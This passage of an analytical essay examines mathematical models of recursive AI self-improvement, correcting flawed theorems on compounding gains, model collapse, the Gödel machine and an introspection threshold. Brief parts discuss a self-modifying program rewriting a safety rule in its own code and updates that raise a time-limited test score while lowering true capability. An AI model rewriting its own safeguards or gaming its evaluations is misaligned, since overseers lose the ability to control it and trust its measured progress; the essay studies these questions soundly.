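Ando tested the loop on a laptop by feeding the output of Llama-3-8B, a small open language model, back to it for ten rounds. With the usual random sampling, the context grew by an average of 21.7 tokens per round and reached 218 tokens. With deterministic decoding, where the model always picks the likeliest next token, average growth was 1.75 tokens per round, and Ando reports that the context settled at 9 tokens after two rounds.

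This is very weak evidence for the two theorems, though Ando describes it as a verification of both. Any program that adds a reply of about 22 tokens in each round would produce the same straight line. Ando didn't estimate Γ or compare runs that started on either side of it, so the experiment couldn't have detected a threshold. The model also had no task, so there was no capability score to track. If anything, the steady increments count against compounding, though ten rounds are too few to rule out a slow acceleration.

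Ando proposed deterministic decoding as a "kill-switch" for such loops because of the contrast between the two runs. Relying on this would be risky, because the proof of unbounded growth doesn't use randomness. A deterministic program that adds the same 20-token sentence to its memory every round also grows forever. The token counts also leave out a three-token header that Ando's program inserts each round. If the headers stay in the context, the context was still growing in the deterministic run.

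### Several agents

The model comes closest to real compounding when agents share their outputs. Ando calls two outputs complementary if they carry more information together than separately, by a factor of 1 + β. If k agents share complementary outputs, each agent's context should grow at least k(1 + β) times as fast as it would alone. With four agents and β = 0.25, that is at least five times as fast. Ando concludes that sharing also divides the threshold by five, but the only clear effect is on how much each round adds.

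The growth so far is steady, but Ando then introduces a condition under which the gains themselves multiply. Each agent i updates in a given round with probability λᵢ, and a gain of one unit at agent j leads to a gain of λᵢ(1 + βᵢⱼ) units at agent i in the next round. These numbers form a matrix with zeros on the diagonal, because an agent's gain has no direct effect on its own next gain. The spectral radius of the matrix is the factor by which the whole group's gains eventually multiply each round, so the gains compound when it is above 1.

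If identical agents each update in half of all rounds and β = 0.2, one unit of gain at any agent leads to 0.6 units at each of the others. With two agents, the spectral radius is 0.6 and the gains die away, but with three it is 1.2 and the gains grow by 20 per cent per round. The same calculation gives a spectral radius of 1.1 for the ten companies in the earlier example, and it would also apply to a network of laboratories.

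This is a proper threshold for compounding, and a gain ratio is the right quantity to look at, but Ando doesn't derive it from the loop. In the single-agent theorem, the context's growth depends on how informative the latest output is, whereas here it depends on how much the other contexts grew in the previous round.

For three agents that update in every round and whose outputs have no extra value in combination, the spectral radius is 2, so their gains should double every round. But if each agent writes 20 tokens per round however much it reads, all three contexts grow by a constant 60 tokens per round. Gains would double only if an agent that received twice as much new material produced twice as much in response. The matrix also implies that an agent working alone stops growing after one round, which contradicts the theorem that a single agent above Γ grows forever.

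### When the noise runs out

Ando's proof that the loop never settles treats the noise as independent draws from a fixed distribution. But the noise is supposed to come from the system's own outputs, which can become less varied over time. Research on model collapse shows how much variety can be lost when each new model learns from text that the previous one wrote.

*RAG Collapse* (2026) explains the mechanism with a die. Roll a fair die ten times and then reweight it to match the results. If no 2 came up, the die can never roll a 2 after that. The chance that at least one of the six numbers is missing after ten rolls is about 73 per cent. If you keep rolling and reweighting, the die will eventually always land on the same number.

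In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved that this happens with probability 1 for any distribution over a fixed list of outcomes if each generation learns only from a finite sample of the previous one's output. They also tested a small language model, OPT-125m, on text from Wikipedia. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28 over several generations when they kept none of the original data. When they kept a random 10 per cent in each generation, the model got only slightly worse.

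Ando discusses model collapse and accepts that a productive loop needs fresh noise from outside. This is a large concession for a model of self-improvement, because much of the improvement may then come from the outside source.

Collapse in training doesn't directly refute the Noise-to-Meaning model, whose weights stay fixed. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a closer case, in which an unchanging model repeatedly processes its own text, and finds that the variety of sentences may even increase. But a model's responses can still collapse when its weights are fixed. *RAG Collapse* found that this happens when the documents the model looks up are ones it wrote itself. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2026) describes a related problem, in which the text a model is working from deteriorates as it generates a long answer.

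Ott proved for two simple statistical models that collapse occurs unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the old data stay in use. If each generation fits a bell curve to 100 samples from the last, the variance typically shrinks by about 1 per cent per generation, and these losses add up, driving it towards zero. If the sample grows from 100 to 400 to 900 and so on, the losses shrink so quickly that they typically total less than 2 per cent, however many generations follow.

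Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is in practice. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Dohmatob and others in which even a tiny share of synthetic data stopped larger training sets from helping. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites Gerstgrasser and others, who avoided collapse by adding synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it. Adding data is closer to what a sensible developer would do, so collapse looks more like an avoidable failure than a general limit on self-improvement.

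To improve, and not only avoid collapse, a loop needs some way to reject its own mistakes. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses retraining on synthetic data that a verifier has filtered, and identifies conditions under which the model gets strictly better in the short term. The result depends on how much synthetic data there is, how biased the verifier is and how strictly it filters. Ando's Ω can't be used to reject mistakes, because it measures how much information an output carries, not whether the output is correct. A long, detailed and mistaken proof could score as highly as a valid one, and the loop would add both to its memory.

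## Lipschitz metrics, bounded gradients and monotone returns

Ando's second model adds a capability metric, which the first one lacked. It also includes a lemma that every self-modification raises capability by at least a certain amount, so a system that kept modifying itself would keep improving. The lemma is false. Its proof treats an upper limit on change as a lower limit. Used correctly, the same kind of assumption limits how fast capability can grow.

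### A trigger that is true by design

The system in the model tracks three numbers between 0 and 1: its confidence c, its prediction error e and the novelty n of what it encounters. They determine an internal reward, which Ando calls an "emotion potential":

f = exp(exp(1.2c − 0.8e + 0.6n)) − 1.

The reward rises with confidence and novelty, and falls with error. Its gradient is a list of three numbers, which give the rate at which the reward changes as c, e and n increase. According to Ando's trigger theorem, the system modifies itself if and only if two conditions hold:

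1. The gradient of the reward is positive.
2. The mutual information between the system's internal state and the outcome it is predicting exceeds a threshold Γ.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is 1 bit if the internal state reveals the result of a fair coin toss in advance, and zero if the state has nothing to do with the toss.

The proof relies on two features of the design. Ando stipulates that the system modifies itself whenever an improvement is "provably attainable", and uses the gain lemma to argue that the two conditions make one attainable. For the converse, the design includes a guard that blocks self-modification unless the information condition holds. The theorem therefore describes a rule the designer chose. A designer could make self-modification depend on an arbitrary condition and prove the same kind of theorem about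 it.

The guard also doesn't match the theorem exactly. True mutual information is hard to compute, so the guard tests an estimate based on the system's predictions. This estimate can be too low but never too high. Suppose the state reveals the coin toss, but the system hasn't learned to use this and always gives heads a 50 per cent chance. The mutual information is 1 bit but the estimate is zero, so the guard would block a self-modification that must happen according to the theorem.

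Whether the first condition holds doesn't depend on the values of c, e and n, because the gradient is always a positive multiple of (1.2, −0.8, 0.6). At Ando's starting values it is about (2.23, −1.49, 1.11), and at other values only its length changes. If "positive" means that every entry is positive, the condition never holds and the system never modifies itself. If it means that the gradient's length or the sum of its entries is positive, the condition always holds and only the information threshold matters. Ando also adds bonuses to the reward for events such as repairing a misunderstanding, but adding a fixed bonus doesn't change the gradient.

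Ando illustrates the trigger with one run of a small neural network, setting Γ to 0.1. The information measure passes 0.1 around step 18 of 150, and self-modification stays on after that. The plot has no capability score, so it doesn't show whether the changes helped. Any network that learns to predict outcomes gains information about them, so ordinary training could produce a similar curve.

A further threshold is supposed to mark the point at which the system goes from adjusting parameters to rewriting its learning algorithm. Ando sets it at Γ / (1 + ε)², where ε is the size of the gradient, and presents it as a stronger condition, but dividing Γ by a number above 1 lowers the threshold. With Γ = 0.1 and ε = 1, it is 0.025, so the system would meet the condition for the most drastic changes before the condition for minor ones.

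A more useful trigger would be a rule that accepts a proposed change exactly when it is a real improvement. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no computer program can apply such a rule to every possible change and always reach a decision. Suppose a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a certain test and 0 otherwise, and the current program scores 0. A candidate replacement can run the rule on its own code, then output 0 if the rule accepts it and 1 if the rule rejects it. If the rule accepts the candidate, it has accepted a program that still scores 0, and if it rejects the candidate, it has rejected a real improvement. The result still holds if the rule can use randomness and may be wrong up to a third of the time.

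A rule can still avoid every false approval if it searches for a proof that the change is an improvement and rejects the change when it finds none within an hour. Such a rule misses some real improvements, but it is about the most that "provably attainable" could mean in a working system.

### An upper limit used as a lower one

The gain lemma connects the model's trigger to capability. Ando assumes that the capability metric is Lipschitz with constant β and that the self-modification rule, which turns the old state into the new one, is Lipschitz with constant M. From these assumptions, Ando concludes that a self-modification with gradient input ε raises capability by at least (β / M) × ε.

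With β = 3, M = 1 and ε = 2, the claimed gain is at least 6 points. But a Lipschitz constant of 3 means that a 2-unit move can gain at most 6 points. The proof mistakes an upper bound for a lower bound twice. It first uses the rule's Lipschitz property to infer that the state must move by at least ε / M, and then uses the metric's Lipschitz property to infer that capability must rise in proportion.

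Two simple counterexamples satisfy the assumptions:

- The metric gives every state 50 points. It is Lipschitz with any constant, including 3, because its output never changes. The lemma guarantees 6 points, but no modification can gain any.
- The metric is a sensible one, but the self-modification rule leaves every state exactly as it was. This rule is Lipschitz with constant 1, and the gain is zero again.

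Capability can also fall. If a change moves the state by 2 units and raises the score by 6 points, undoing it moves the state just as far and loses the 6 points. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, note that a random edit almost always breaks a working program, so we can tell very little about whether a system gets better from how far it moves.

A looser estimate of the Lipschitz constant also increases the lemma's "guaranteed" gain. Any metric that is Lipschitz with constant 3 is also Lipschitz with constant 300, because a change of at most 3 points per unit is also at most 300. Using 300 in the formula raises the gain from 6 points to 600, although neither the system nor the metric has changed.

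It even contradicts Ando's example of a capability metric, expected accuracy on a task. While c, e and n stay between 0 and 1, the length of the reward gradient never falls below about 1.1. If β / M were 0.05, each self-modification would add at least 5.5 percentage points, so nineteen would take any system past 100 per cent accuracy.

### The linear cap

To get a valid result from a Lipschitz metric, suppose that no self-modification moves the state by more than D units. Each one then changes capability by at most βD points, and these limits add up. After n steps,

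capability ≤ starting capability + n × βD.

With β = 3 and D = 2, each step can add at most 6 points, so a system that starts at 100 points can have at most 400 after 50 steps. Growth is therefore at most linear in the number of steps. Individual gains may still increase up to the 6-point limit, but they can't keep growing by a fixed percentage. The toy system with a gain ratio of 1.1 and a first gain of 10 points would exceed even a limit of 60 points per step by its twentieth round.

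The cap limits gains per step rather than per year, so constant gains still produce a finite-time singularity if each step takes half as long as the one before, as in Ord's example. The Lipschitz condition here applies to the metric. A Lipschitz condition on the growth equation itself is a different assumption, and it allows exponential growth.

Ando's assumptions don't limit the size of a step, although they seem to. The model clips the reward gradient, shrinking any gradient longer than a set maximum. This bounds one input to the self-modification rule, but the rule could still turn a small input into a very large change. The rule is also Lipschitz, but that only limits how much its results differ when it starts from different states, not how far it moves any one state.

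For example, suppose the state is a single positive number and the rule doubles it regardless of the gradient. The rule is Lipschitz with constant 2. If capability equals the state, the metric is Lipschitz with constant 1, and capability goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8. So capability can compound forever with a Lipschitz metric and a clipped gradient. To rule this out, Ando would need to assume that the state changes by at most a fixed multiple of the gradient's size. Clipping the gradient would then limit each step, and the linear cap would follow.

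Real capability scores often fail to be Lipschitz. As a model's weights change gradually, its answer to a question can flip from wrong to right, which makes its score jump. On ARC-Easy, a test of four-choice science questions with 2,376 questions in its test set, one flip changes the score by about 0.04 percentage points. No Lipschitz constant can bound this jump, because the change in weights that causes it can be arbitrarily small. A score based on the probability that the model gives to each right answer avoids this problem, because probabilities change smoothly.

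Even a smooth score may need a very large Lipschitz constant. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set a few individual weights to zero in OLMo-1B, a language model with 1.28 billion weights. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 61 to 27 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and its perplexity rose more than 3,600-fold. Four other models suffered similar damage. In five more, removing the largest weights had no measurable effect, though choosing weights by size alone may have missed the critical ones.

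In this experiment, tiny edits caused large losses, and in the MIT experiment described earlier, a small edit produced a gain of 40 points. If the constant has to cover such cases, the linear cap is usually too high to be a useful limit.

An upper limit on change is more useful for safety. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers a controller that steers a machine past obstacles. Suppose the machine stays at least 10 cm from any obstacle in every test scenario, and changing the controller by one unit shifts the machine's path by at most 4 cm. Any modification smaller than 2.5 units is safe in those scenarios, so engineers can approve it without rerunning them. If they can only show a limit of 8 cm per unit, they can approve only changes below 1.25 units. A looser constant makes this check more cautious, whereas it increases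 the promised gain in the gain lemma. The check does not show whether the modified controller is any better.

### Stability and unbounded growth

Ando also argues that capability must either settle at a finite limit or rise to infinity, and then adds a corollary that the system's state never leaves a certain region. These two results conflict, because capability can't rise to infinity in any system the corollary covers. Under the corollary, a state that starts within K / β of the origin, where K is the maximum gradient length, always stays within K / β + MK of it. With K = 6, β = 3 and M = 1, the state starts at most 2 units from the origin and never gets further than 8, so it is never more than 10 units from where it started. A capability metric with a Lipschitz constant of 3 can't rise by more than 30 points over that distance.

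The corollary doesn't follow from the assumptions either. A rule that adds 1 to the state at every step is Lipschitz with constant 1, and it eventually leaves any region of finite size. So the model doesn't show that a self-improving system is stable or that it could grow without limit.

A system that alternates between two states, one scoring 50 points and the other 51, contradicts the claim that capability must settle or rise to infinity. The proof adds capability to a fixed share of all the reward received so far, and concludes that this total settles. But without outside penalties, the total keeps rising by at least a fixed amount per step, because the internal reward is never below 0.56 while c, e and n stay between 0 and 1. The error is another reversed inequality, because Ando shows that the total tends to rise, then applies a theorem about quantities that tend to fall.

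### Gains that never turn negative

Even if a system modifies itself infinitely often, as Ando argues it might, and every change helps, its capability can still level off. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove this for coding agents that keep revising a program whose quality is scored between 0 and 1. If the first draft scores 0.6, all later gains together can't exceed 0.4. At most 40 rounds can add 0.01 or more, and at most 400 can add 0.001 or more, so the gains must shrink towards zero. They checked the algebra in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. They call the result "strict diminishing returns", but a gain can still be larger than the one before it.

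They also show that if gains stay above some fixed positive minimum, however small, quality grows without limit and no score with a maximum can describe it. Their claim that an agent needs such a minimum to escape a ceiling is too strong, because the earlier series of gains, 10, 10/2, 10/3 and so on, has no such minimum and its total still grows without limit.

In their experiment with 55 real software problems, the agents gained less and less from each extra round of revision. This levelling-off is hard to interpret because gains on any score with a maximum must eventually shrink, and because the problems still unsolved were fewer and harder. An agent whose underlying ability was rising steadily could produce the same curve.

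A change that improves a system now may make later improvement harder. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies systems that can switch to more flexible models of their data. A model flexible enough to fit any pattern can match all its training examples and still be useless on new ones. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that if flexibility can grow without limit, changes that raise a system's performance now can leave it unable to learn tasks it could have learned before. They propose accepting a change only if it improves results on separate validation data and keeps flexibility below a fixed cap.

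The damage is possible but not inevitable, because the theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every possible source of data, and large neural networks often learn well despite being flexible enough to memorise their training examples. The two results are still in tension, since Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that an agent can escape its ceiling only if the set of changes it can make keeps growing, and a cap on flexibility might prevent that growth.

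The measured gains might also not be real. Moser and colleagues show that if each test has a time limit, improvements can be selected reliably from a finite list, but only as measured by the time-limited score. They then construct a series of updates that each raise this score while lowering the true score. Similarly, a company that tested each new version of an agent for ten minutes could record progress with every update, even if each one made the agent better in the first ten minutes and worse after that.

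### A condition that does guarantee a gain

A correct version of the gain lemma needs a smooth metric and changes that point in a useful direction. The gradient of the capability metric points in the direction of fastest increase, and its length G is the slope in that direction. The metric is smooth with constant L if its gradient is Lipschitz with constant L. The slope then can't change abruptly, so a direction that leads uphill keeps leading uphill for some distance.

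Suppose a self-modification moves the state by η times the gradient, where η is a step size that the designer chooses. A standard result in the *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023), turned round from minimising to maximising, says that the gain is at least

η × (1 − ηL/2) × G².

For example, let the state be a single number h and let capability be 100 − h²/4, which peaks at 100 points when h = 0. This metric has L = 0.5. At h = −8, the score is 84 and the slope is 4.

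| Step size η | New state | New score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 96 | 12 |
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 16 |
| 4 | 8 | 84 | 0 |
| 5 | 12 | 64 | −20 |

In this example the formula gives the gains exactly. The guaranteed gain is largest at η = 1/L, where it equals G²/(2L), and falls to zero at η = 2/L. With a larger η, the system may step past the peak and end up lower than it started, even though it moves in the best possible direction.

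A step doesn't have to follow the gradient exactly to guarantee a gain. For a step of length d at an angle θ to the gradient, the gain is at least Gd cos θ − Ld²/2. With the same slope and smoothness, a step of length 4 straight uphill gains at least 12 points. At 60 degrees it gains at least 4, and beyond about 76 degrees a gain is no longer guaranteed. At a right angle the step could lose 4 points. In a model with a million weights, a random direction is typically within about a tenth of a degree of a right angle, so a random change has no useful guaranteed gain unless it is extremely small.

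Ando's system follows the gradient of its internal reward, so the repaired lemma applies only if raising the reward also raises capability. The reward can easily rise without any gain in capability. Ando bases confidence on how strongly the system's predictions favour one answer. Doubling all the numbers that a network converts into probabilities increases its confidence, and so its reward, but leaves its most probable answer and its accuracy unchanged.

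Subramanian and colleagues found a much worse mismatch when they trained small parts of OLMo-1B. When they trained only its 4,096 largest weights, performance on the training examples improved, but accuracy on the test questions fell from 61 to 26 per cent. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the layers that contain most of the largest ones, test accuracy rose to 64 per cent. The training objective was the same in both cases, so progress on that objective alone doesn't show whether a system is becoming more capable.

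The repaired condition also doesn't cover code edits, a large part of self-modification, because they are discrete changes with no gradient. Developers can test an edit and discard it if the score falls. This prevents negative measured gains but doesn't guarantee that the next gain will be of any particular size.

### Gains that grow with capability

A guaranteed gain at each step isn't enough for compounding. With a fixed step size, the guaranteed gain in the repaired lemma depends on the slope, so it increases only if the slope gets steeper as capability rises.

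If a metric has a maximum, however, its slope must approach zero as the system nears that maximum. The *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* shows that the square of the slope is at most 2L times the distance left to the top. In the example, a system at 84 points has 16 left to gain, so its slope is at most 4. At 96 points, the slope is at most 2. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) concludes that for bounded functions, the slopes along the path must eventually become small. Each guaranteed gain then becomes small as well.

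Capability grows by a fixed percentage per step if the square of the slope rises in proportion to capability. This happens when capability is h²/4, which has no maximum. Starting from h = 20 with η = 0.2, each step multiplies h by 1.1 and capability by 1.21, so capability goes from 100 to 121 to about 146. The slope has no upper limit, so the metric isn't Lipschitz and the linear cap doesn't apply.

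Smoothness also imposes a cap, though a weaker one. If capability is never negative, the square of the slope is at most 2L times capability, so a step of η times the gradient can't raise capability by more than a fraction 2Lη × (1 + ηL/2) of its current level. With L = 0.5 and η = 0.2 this is 21 per cent, exactly the growth in the example. A smooth metric therefore allows capability to grow exponentially in the number of steps, but the growth rate can't rise without limit. An unlimited rise would require the step size to increase with capability, or the slope to change ever more abruptly, so that no single L covered every state.

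These formulas leave out recursion because they treat the choice of step as fixed. A more capable system might choose better directions, which would reduce the angle θ. In the earlier example, going from 60 degrees to a perfect direction raises the guaranteed gain from 4 points to 12, but the direction can't improve any further. Luuk's simulated agents reached a similar limit once they always picked the right hypothesis. To keep its gains growing then, a system would have to use its extra capability to find steeper slopes or make larger changes that still help.

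## What a system must contain to keep improving itself

A gain ratio or an elasticity measures how much a system gets back from each improvement. Other proposed thresholds depend on what the system contains. On this view, a system that lacks an essential part, such as a description of itself or an independent check on its work, will stall or get worse however large its first gains are.

### Von Neumann's critical complexity

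In the late 1940s, John von Neumann asked why machines could make only things simpler than themselves, while living things have offspring as complex as they are and, over many generations, more complex. Zhang and colleagues quote his answer at length. He proposed a critical size below which automata can build only simpler automata, and above which they can build equally or more complex ones in a process that, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". He never defined complexity exactly, but he meant the difficulty of the tasks a machine can do, not the number of parts it has.

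To show that a machine could reach the critical size, he designed one that reproduces itself. It floats among a practically unlimited supply of loose parts. It has a constructor, a copier, a controller and a tape that describes the other three. It reproduces in three steps:

1. The copier makes two copies of the tape without interpreting it.
2. The constructor follows the instructions on one copy and builds a new constructor, copier and controller from loose parts.
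3. The controller attaches the other copy to the new machine and lets it go.

Von Neumann's tape describes only the three modules. It doesn't need to describe itself, because the copier can duplicate a tape without a description of it. A tape that did describe itself would have to contain a description of that description, and so on forever.

Exact copies are no more complex than their parent, so complexity can rise only if the tape changes. Suppose the tape also describes a gripper, and a random error improves the design. The offspring gets the better gripper and a tape that describes it, so every later generation inherits the improvement. An error in the description of the constructor, copier or controller would usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce.

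Reproduction alone isn't enough for a system to keep improving itself. In 1984 Christopher Langton made a self-reproducing pattern much simpler than earlier ones by leaving out the universal constructor, but without it the pattern can't build arbitrary new designs.

Above the critical size, a line of machines can keep its improvements, but the design doesn't produce improvements or make one lead to a larger one. Software meets the condition almost trivially, because a computer copies a complex program as easily as a simple one, but an AI system could copy itself perfectly forever and still have a gain ratio of zero.

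### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, relies on proofs to improve itself, unlike von Neumann's machine, which relies on lucky errors. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher that runs alongside that program, and a set of axioms about its hardware, initial software, environment and rewards. Its utility is the expected total reward from the present until the end of its lifetime.

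The searcher looks for a rewriting program together with a proof of this statement:

expected utility if the rewrite runs at time t > expected utility if the machine carries on searching.

If it finds a valid proof before time t, the rewrite runs. It may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem shows that if the utility can be written formally and the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine carries out is better, in expectation, than waiting for a different one. For example, suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left, earns 1 point per step with its current program and can rewrite itself only once. Switching now to a program that earns 1.2 points per step would earn 1,200 points. If another 100 steps of searching would turn up a program that earns 1.3 points per step, waiting would earn 1,270, so the machine shouldn't switch yet. If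 that search would take 400 steps, waiting would earn only 1,180, so switching now is better. The comparison is global because the value of waiting takes into account every rewrite the searcher might find later.

The machine's axioms have to be true of the world and not just consistent, since consistent axioms can still be false. If they wrongly state that a chip never overheats, the machine might prove that it should run the chip faster, and destroy the chip by doing so.

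The theorem also doesn't promise that the machine will ever rewrite itself. A Gödel machine that finds no proof runs its first program forever, and there are several reasons to expect proofs to be rare:

- The proof has to cover the machine's whole future, including whatever its present searcher would have found.
- Engineers learn whether most changes to an AI system help by trying them. Axioms about hardware and rewards don't imply that a new training method will work.
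- By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system of this kind can't prove that everything it proves is true. The machine therefore has no blanket proof that it can trust a successor that reasons from the same axioms, and researchers have found only partial ways round this.
- Yampolskiy classes the Gödel machine with brute-force methods, which are infeasible in practice. There are about 10³⁰ candidate programs of just 100 bits.

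Moser and colleagues had earlier shown that no program can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Developers of recent self-modifying agents have mostly given up on proving that a change is an improvement, and they test changes on benchmarks instead.

### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues propose that an AI system's counterpart to von Neumann's tape is the ability to simulate itself. They call this introspection, by which they mean a computation, not self-awareness.

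They start from programs that print their own source code, known as quines. Like von Neumann's machine, a quine holds a description that it uses twice, once as instructions and once as text to copy. A result from 1938, Kleene's second recursion theorem, generalises the trick, so that a program can obtain its own code and do any computation on it. Zhang and colleagues choose a computation with three stages:

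1. A simulator, f, runs the program's own code for at most T steps.
2. An evaluator, V, scores the run.
3. A modifier, M, edits the code in the light of the score.

If S₀ is the first program, its output is the code of the next, S₁ = M(V(f(S₀))). S₁ then does the same to produce S₂, and so on. (The equation that Zhang and colleagues give makes the program behave like its edited version instead of printing it, but a small change to how they apply Kleene's theorem fixes this.)

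The conjecture is that, in this formal model, a system can keep modifying itself only if its first self-improving program has this architecture. The architecture doesn't guarantee that performance rises.

Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem in each direction. According to their completeness theorem, any program with the architecture can turn into any other program in finitely many steps. This is false as stated, because each program stores its own modifier and so has exactly one successor. A program whose modifier returns the code unchanged never turns into anything else. The proof substitutes a different modifier, which runs through all possible strings and finally installs the target. It therefore shows only that, for any target, someone could choose a modifier that leads there.

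This weakens Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that only a barrier outside the program is secure. They argue that a program can always rewrite a safety rule in its own code, but a modifier that never touches the rule would preserve it. An outside barrier is still sensible for a system whose edits nobody can predict.

The necessity theorem assumes that a system is finite, gets no copy of its code from outside and can compute the result of any edit to any part of itself. One such edit changes nothing, and computing its result means writing out the system's entire code. A finite program can't contain a complete copy of itself alongside other code, so it must store a compact description and expand it, as a quine does.

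Real agents don't meet these assumptions and don't need to. A program on an ordinary computer can open its own source file. Zhang and colleagues accept that such a system needs no internal description, but say it depends on outside support. Researchers gave the same kind of support to the model that edited its own 27 billion weights in the experiment described earlier.

A system also doesn't have to be able to edit every part of itself to keep improving. It could leave its simulator alone and work on everything else. However, *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024) argues that making a fixed part editable can raise the best performance a system could reach but not lower it, because the system could always leave that part as it was. More freedom can also make learning harder, so the system may not get closer to that best performance.

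Zhang and colleagues judge that today's language models show only "quasi-introspection". The evidence they cite is mixed. In one study, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour. A study of 21 models found no sign that models have special access to their own knowledge of language.

### Improvement without introspection

Evolution produced people without simulating itself, so it is the obvious counterexample to a strong version of the conjecture. Selection makes this possible, and a small calculation shows how large its effect can be. Take a string of 20 bits, 10 of them correct, and flip one bit at random in each round. If the search keeps a flip only when it increases the number of correct bits, all 20 will be correct after about 59 rounds on average. If it keeps every flip, the average is over a million rounds. Neither search has a model of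 itself, and they differ only in selection.

The first search never gets better at searching, and it stops at 20. But selection can also improve the search itself if offspring inherit the rate of random change along with everything else. Introspection could make progress much faster, since a system that predicts the effect of an edit can skip many failed trials, but a speed advantage is different from a threshold.

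Zhang and colleagues are inconsistent about random mutation. When describing von Neumann's machines, they explain how random mutation and inheritance can build more sophisticated automata, but in an appendix they place random mutation below the threshold, where complexity decays. The first account fits von Neumann's design, which is above his threshold because it can pass on random changes. Zhang and colleagues could limit the conjecture to edits that a system works out for itself, but that would exclude evolution by definition, and the conjecture would no longer show that sustained improvement needs introspection. Their completeness proof also relies on blind search, since it reaches its target by listing every string in order.

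### Evidence from outside

A system also needs some way to tell better from worse. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, argues that a model trained on its own output has no such signal. A model that copied itself perfectly would simply stay the same. Real copying adds random errors, and Zenil tracks how they build up in the average of what a model generates. If a share α of each generation's training data is real and the rest comes from the previous model, then

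new error = (1 − α) × old error + random error.

Suppose each random error has a variance of 1. With no real data, the total variance rises by 1 per generation without limit. With 10 per cent real data it levels off at about 5.3, and with 1 per cent at about 50. If the real share shrinks towards zero, the variance again grows without limit, unless the training sets grow enough to shrink the random errors.

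Zenil also applies the data-processing inequality, a standard result of information theory. A model that learns only from another model's output can't end up with more information about the real world than the other model had. This is correct, but capability also depends on computation. The rules of chess contain all the information needed to play perfectly, yet a program that knows them can get far stronger by playing against itself.

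Zenil handles such cases by counting the rules of a game as an outside signal, because they stay the same whatever the program learns. Proof checkers, laboratory measurements and trusted speed tests also count. Many current systems already meet the condition under this definition. Chen and colleagues found that almost all the work they surveyed uses an automatic signal that people then audit, and that improvement is strongest where the check is most reliable. Formal verifiers rank highest, and a model's evaluation of its own work ranks lowest. The condition is harder to meet for choosing which research questions to pursue, because no checker exists for that choice.

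A second language model may be a poor substitute for an outside check because it may share the mistakes of the model it is judging. Zenil tested 26 versions of language models on predicting strings of digits and compared the part of their behaviour that no mixture of the test's rules could explain. That part correlated at 0.47 between models from the same family and 0.29 between models from different families. Zenil chose this comparison after another had shown no effect of family, so it is only tentative evidence.

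Zenil also argues that open-ended progress needs "symbolic model synthesis", in which a system builds explicit candidate mechanisms, such as equations, programs or simulators, and tests their predictions. Any system that does this counts, including a language model that writes a program, runs it and revises it when a test fails. The formula above supports the need for outside evidence but doesn't show that a system must use explicit models to benefit from that evidence. Zenil hypothesizes that better model-building would in turn speed up improvement.

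### What self-revision can compute

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves a different kind of limit. Self-revision cannot make an uncomputable task computable, provided that a program could carry out every revision using the system's existing resources. A yes-or-no task is computable if one program answers it correctly for every input and always stops. The system may rewrite its solver, its evaluator and its improver any finite number of times before it answers, but one fixed program could simulate the whole history of revisions and give the same answers. No such system can therefore solve the halting problem, which is to decide for every program whether it eventually stops.

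This puts no limit on practical improvement. In Lu's example, an agent has a slow method that works for every number. The agent stores the answers for 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the range it can answer quickly grows forever. Every chip design or training program is a finite object, so some program can output it. A system could become vastly more capable without leaving what Lu calls its "layer".

Tools and experiments don't usually move a system out of its layer either. Software tools, including other language models, are themselves computable, and a finite record of experiments or conversations could be part of the program. Only unlimited access to a source of uncomputable answers would move the system out, and Lu gives no reason to think people are such a source.

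Outside input can supply missing facts. If two situations look identical to a system but require different answers, no amount of thought will let it get both right. For example, a system can't work out which of two goals a user has privately chosen if everything it can observe is the same in both cases, but one truthful message can tell it which goal the user chose.

It can be hard to tell when a system no longer needs such help. Suppose a teacher answers yes or no about numbers, and the system learns that 3 (011 in binary) gets a no, while 5 (101) and 6 (110) get a yes. The rule might be "yes if the last two digits differ" or "yes if the first of the three digits is 1". Both rules fit all three answers, but they give different answers for 1 (001). In one of Lu's simulations, a system that stopped asking its teacher once its predictions had settled still had an error rate above 2 per cent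 in 193 of 600 trials. Lu shows that a system can determine when to stop asking if it has a correct description of all the possible rules, but that no general method can extract such a description from arbitrary programs.

### Staying able to learn

The earlier theorem by Wang and colleagues gives an exact condition under which self-modification preserves the ability to learn. They measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples on which a set of models can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. In their example, a model answers yes wherever a polynomial curve is above zero. Curves of degree 9 have a VC dimension of 10, so they can fit any labels, even random ones, on some sets of ten examples. If the system raises the degree whenever this improves the fit, the VC dimension can grow without limit.

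According to the theorem, enough examples are still guaranteed to bring the system close to the best model it could ever reach, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the set of all models it could ever reach has a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each version separately isn't enough, because every version might contain just one model, with a dimension of zero, while the versions together cover every possible pattern of answers.

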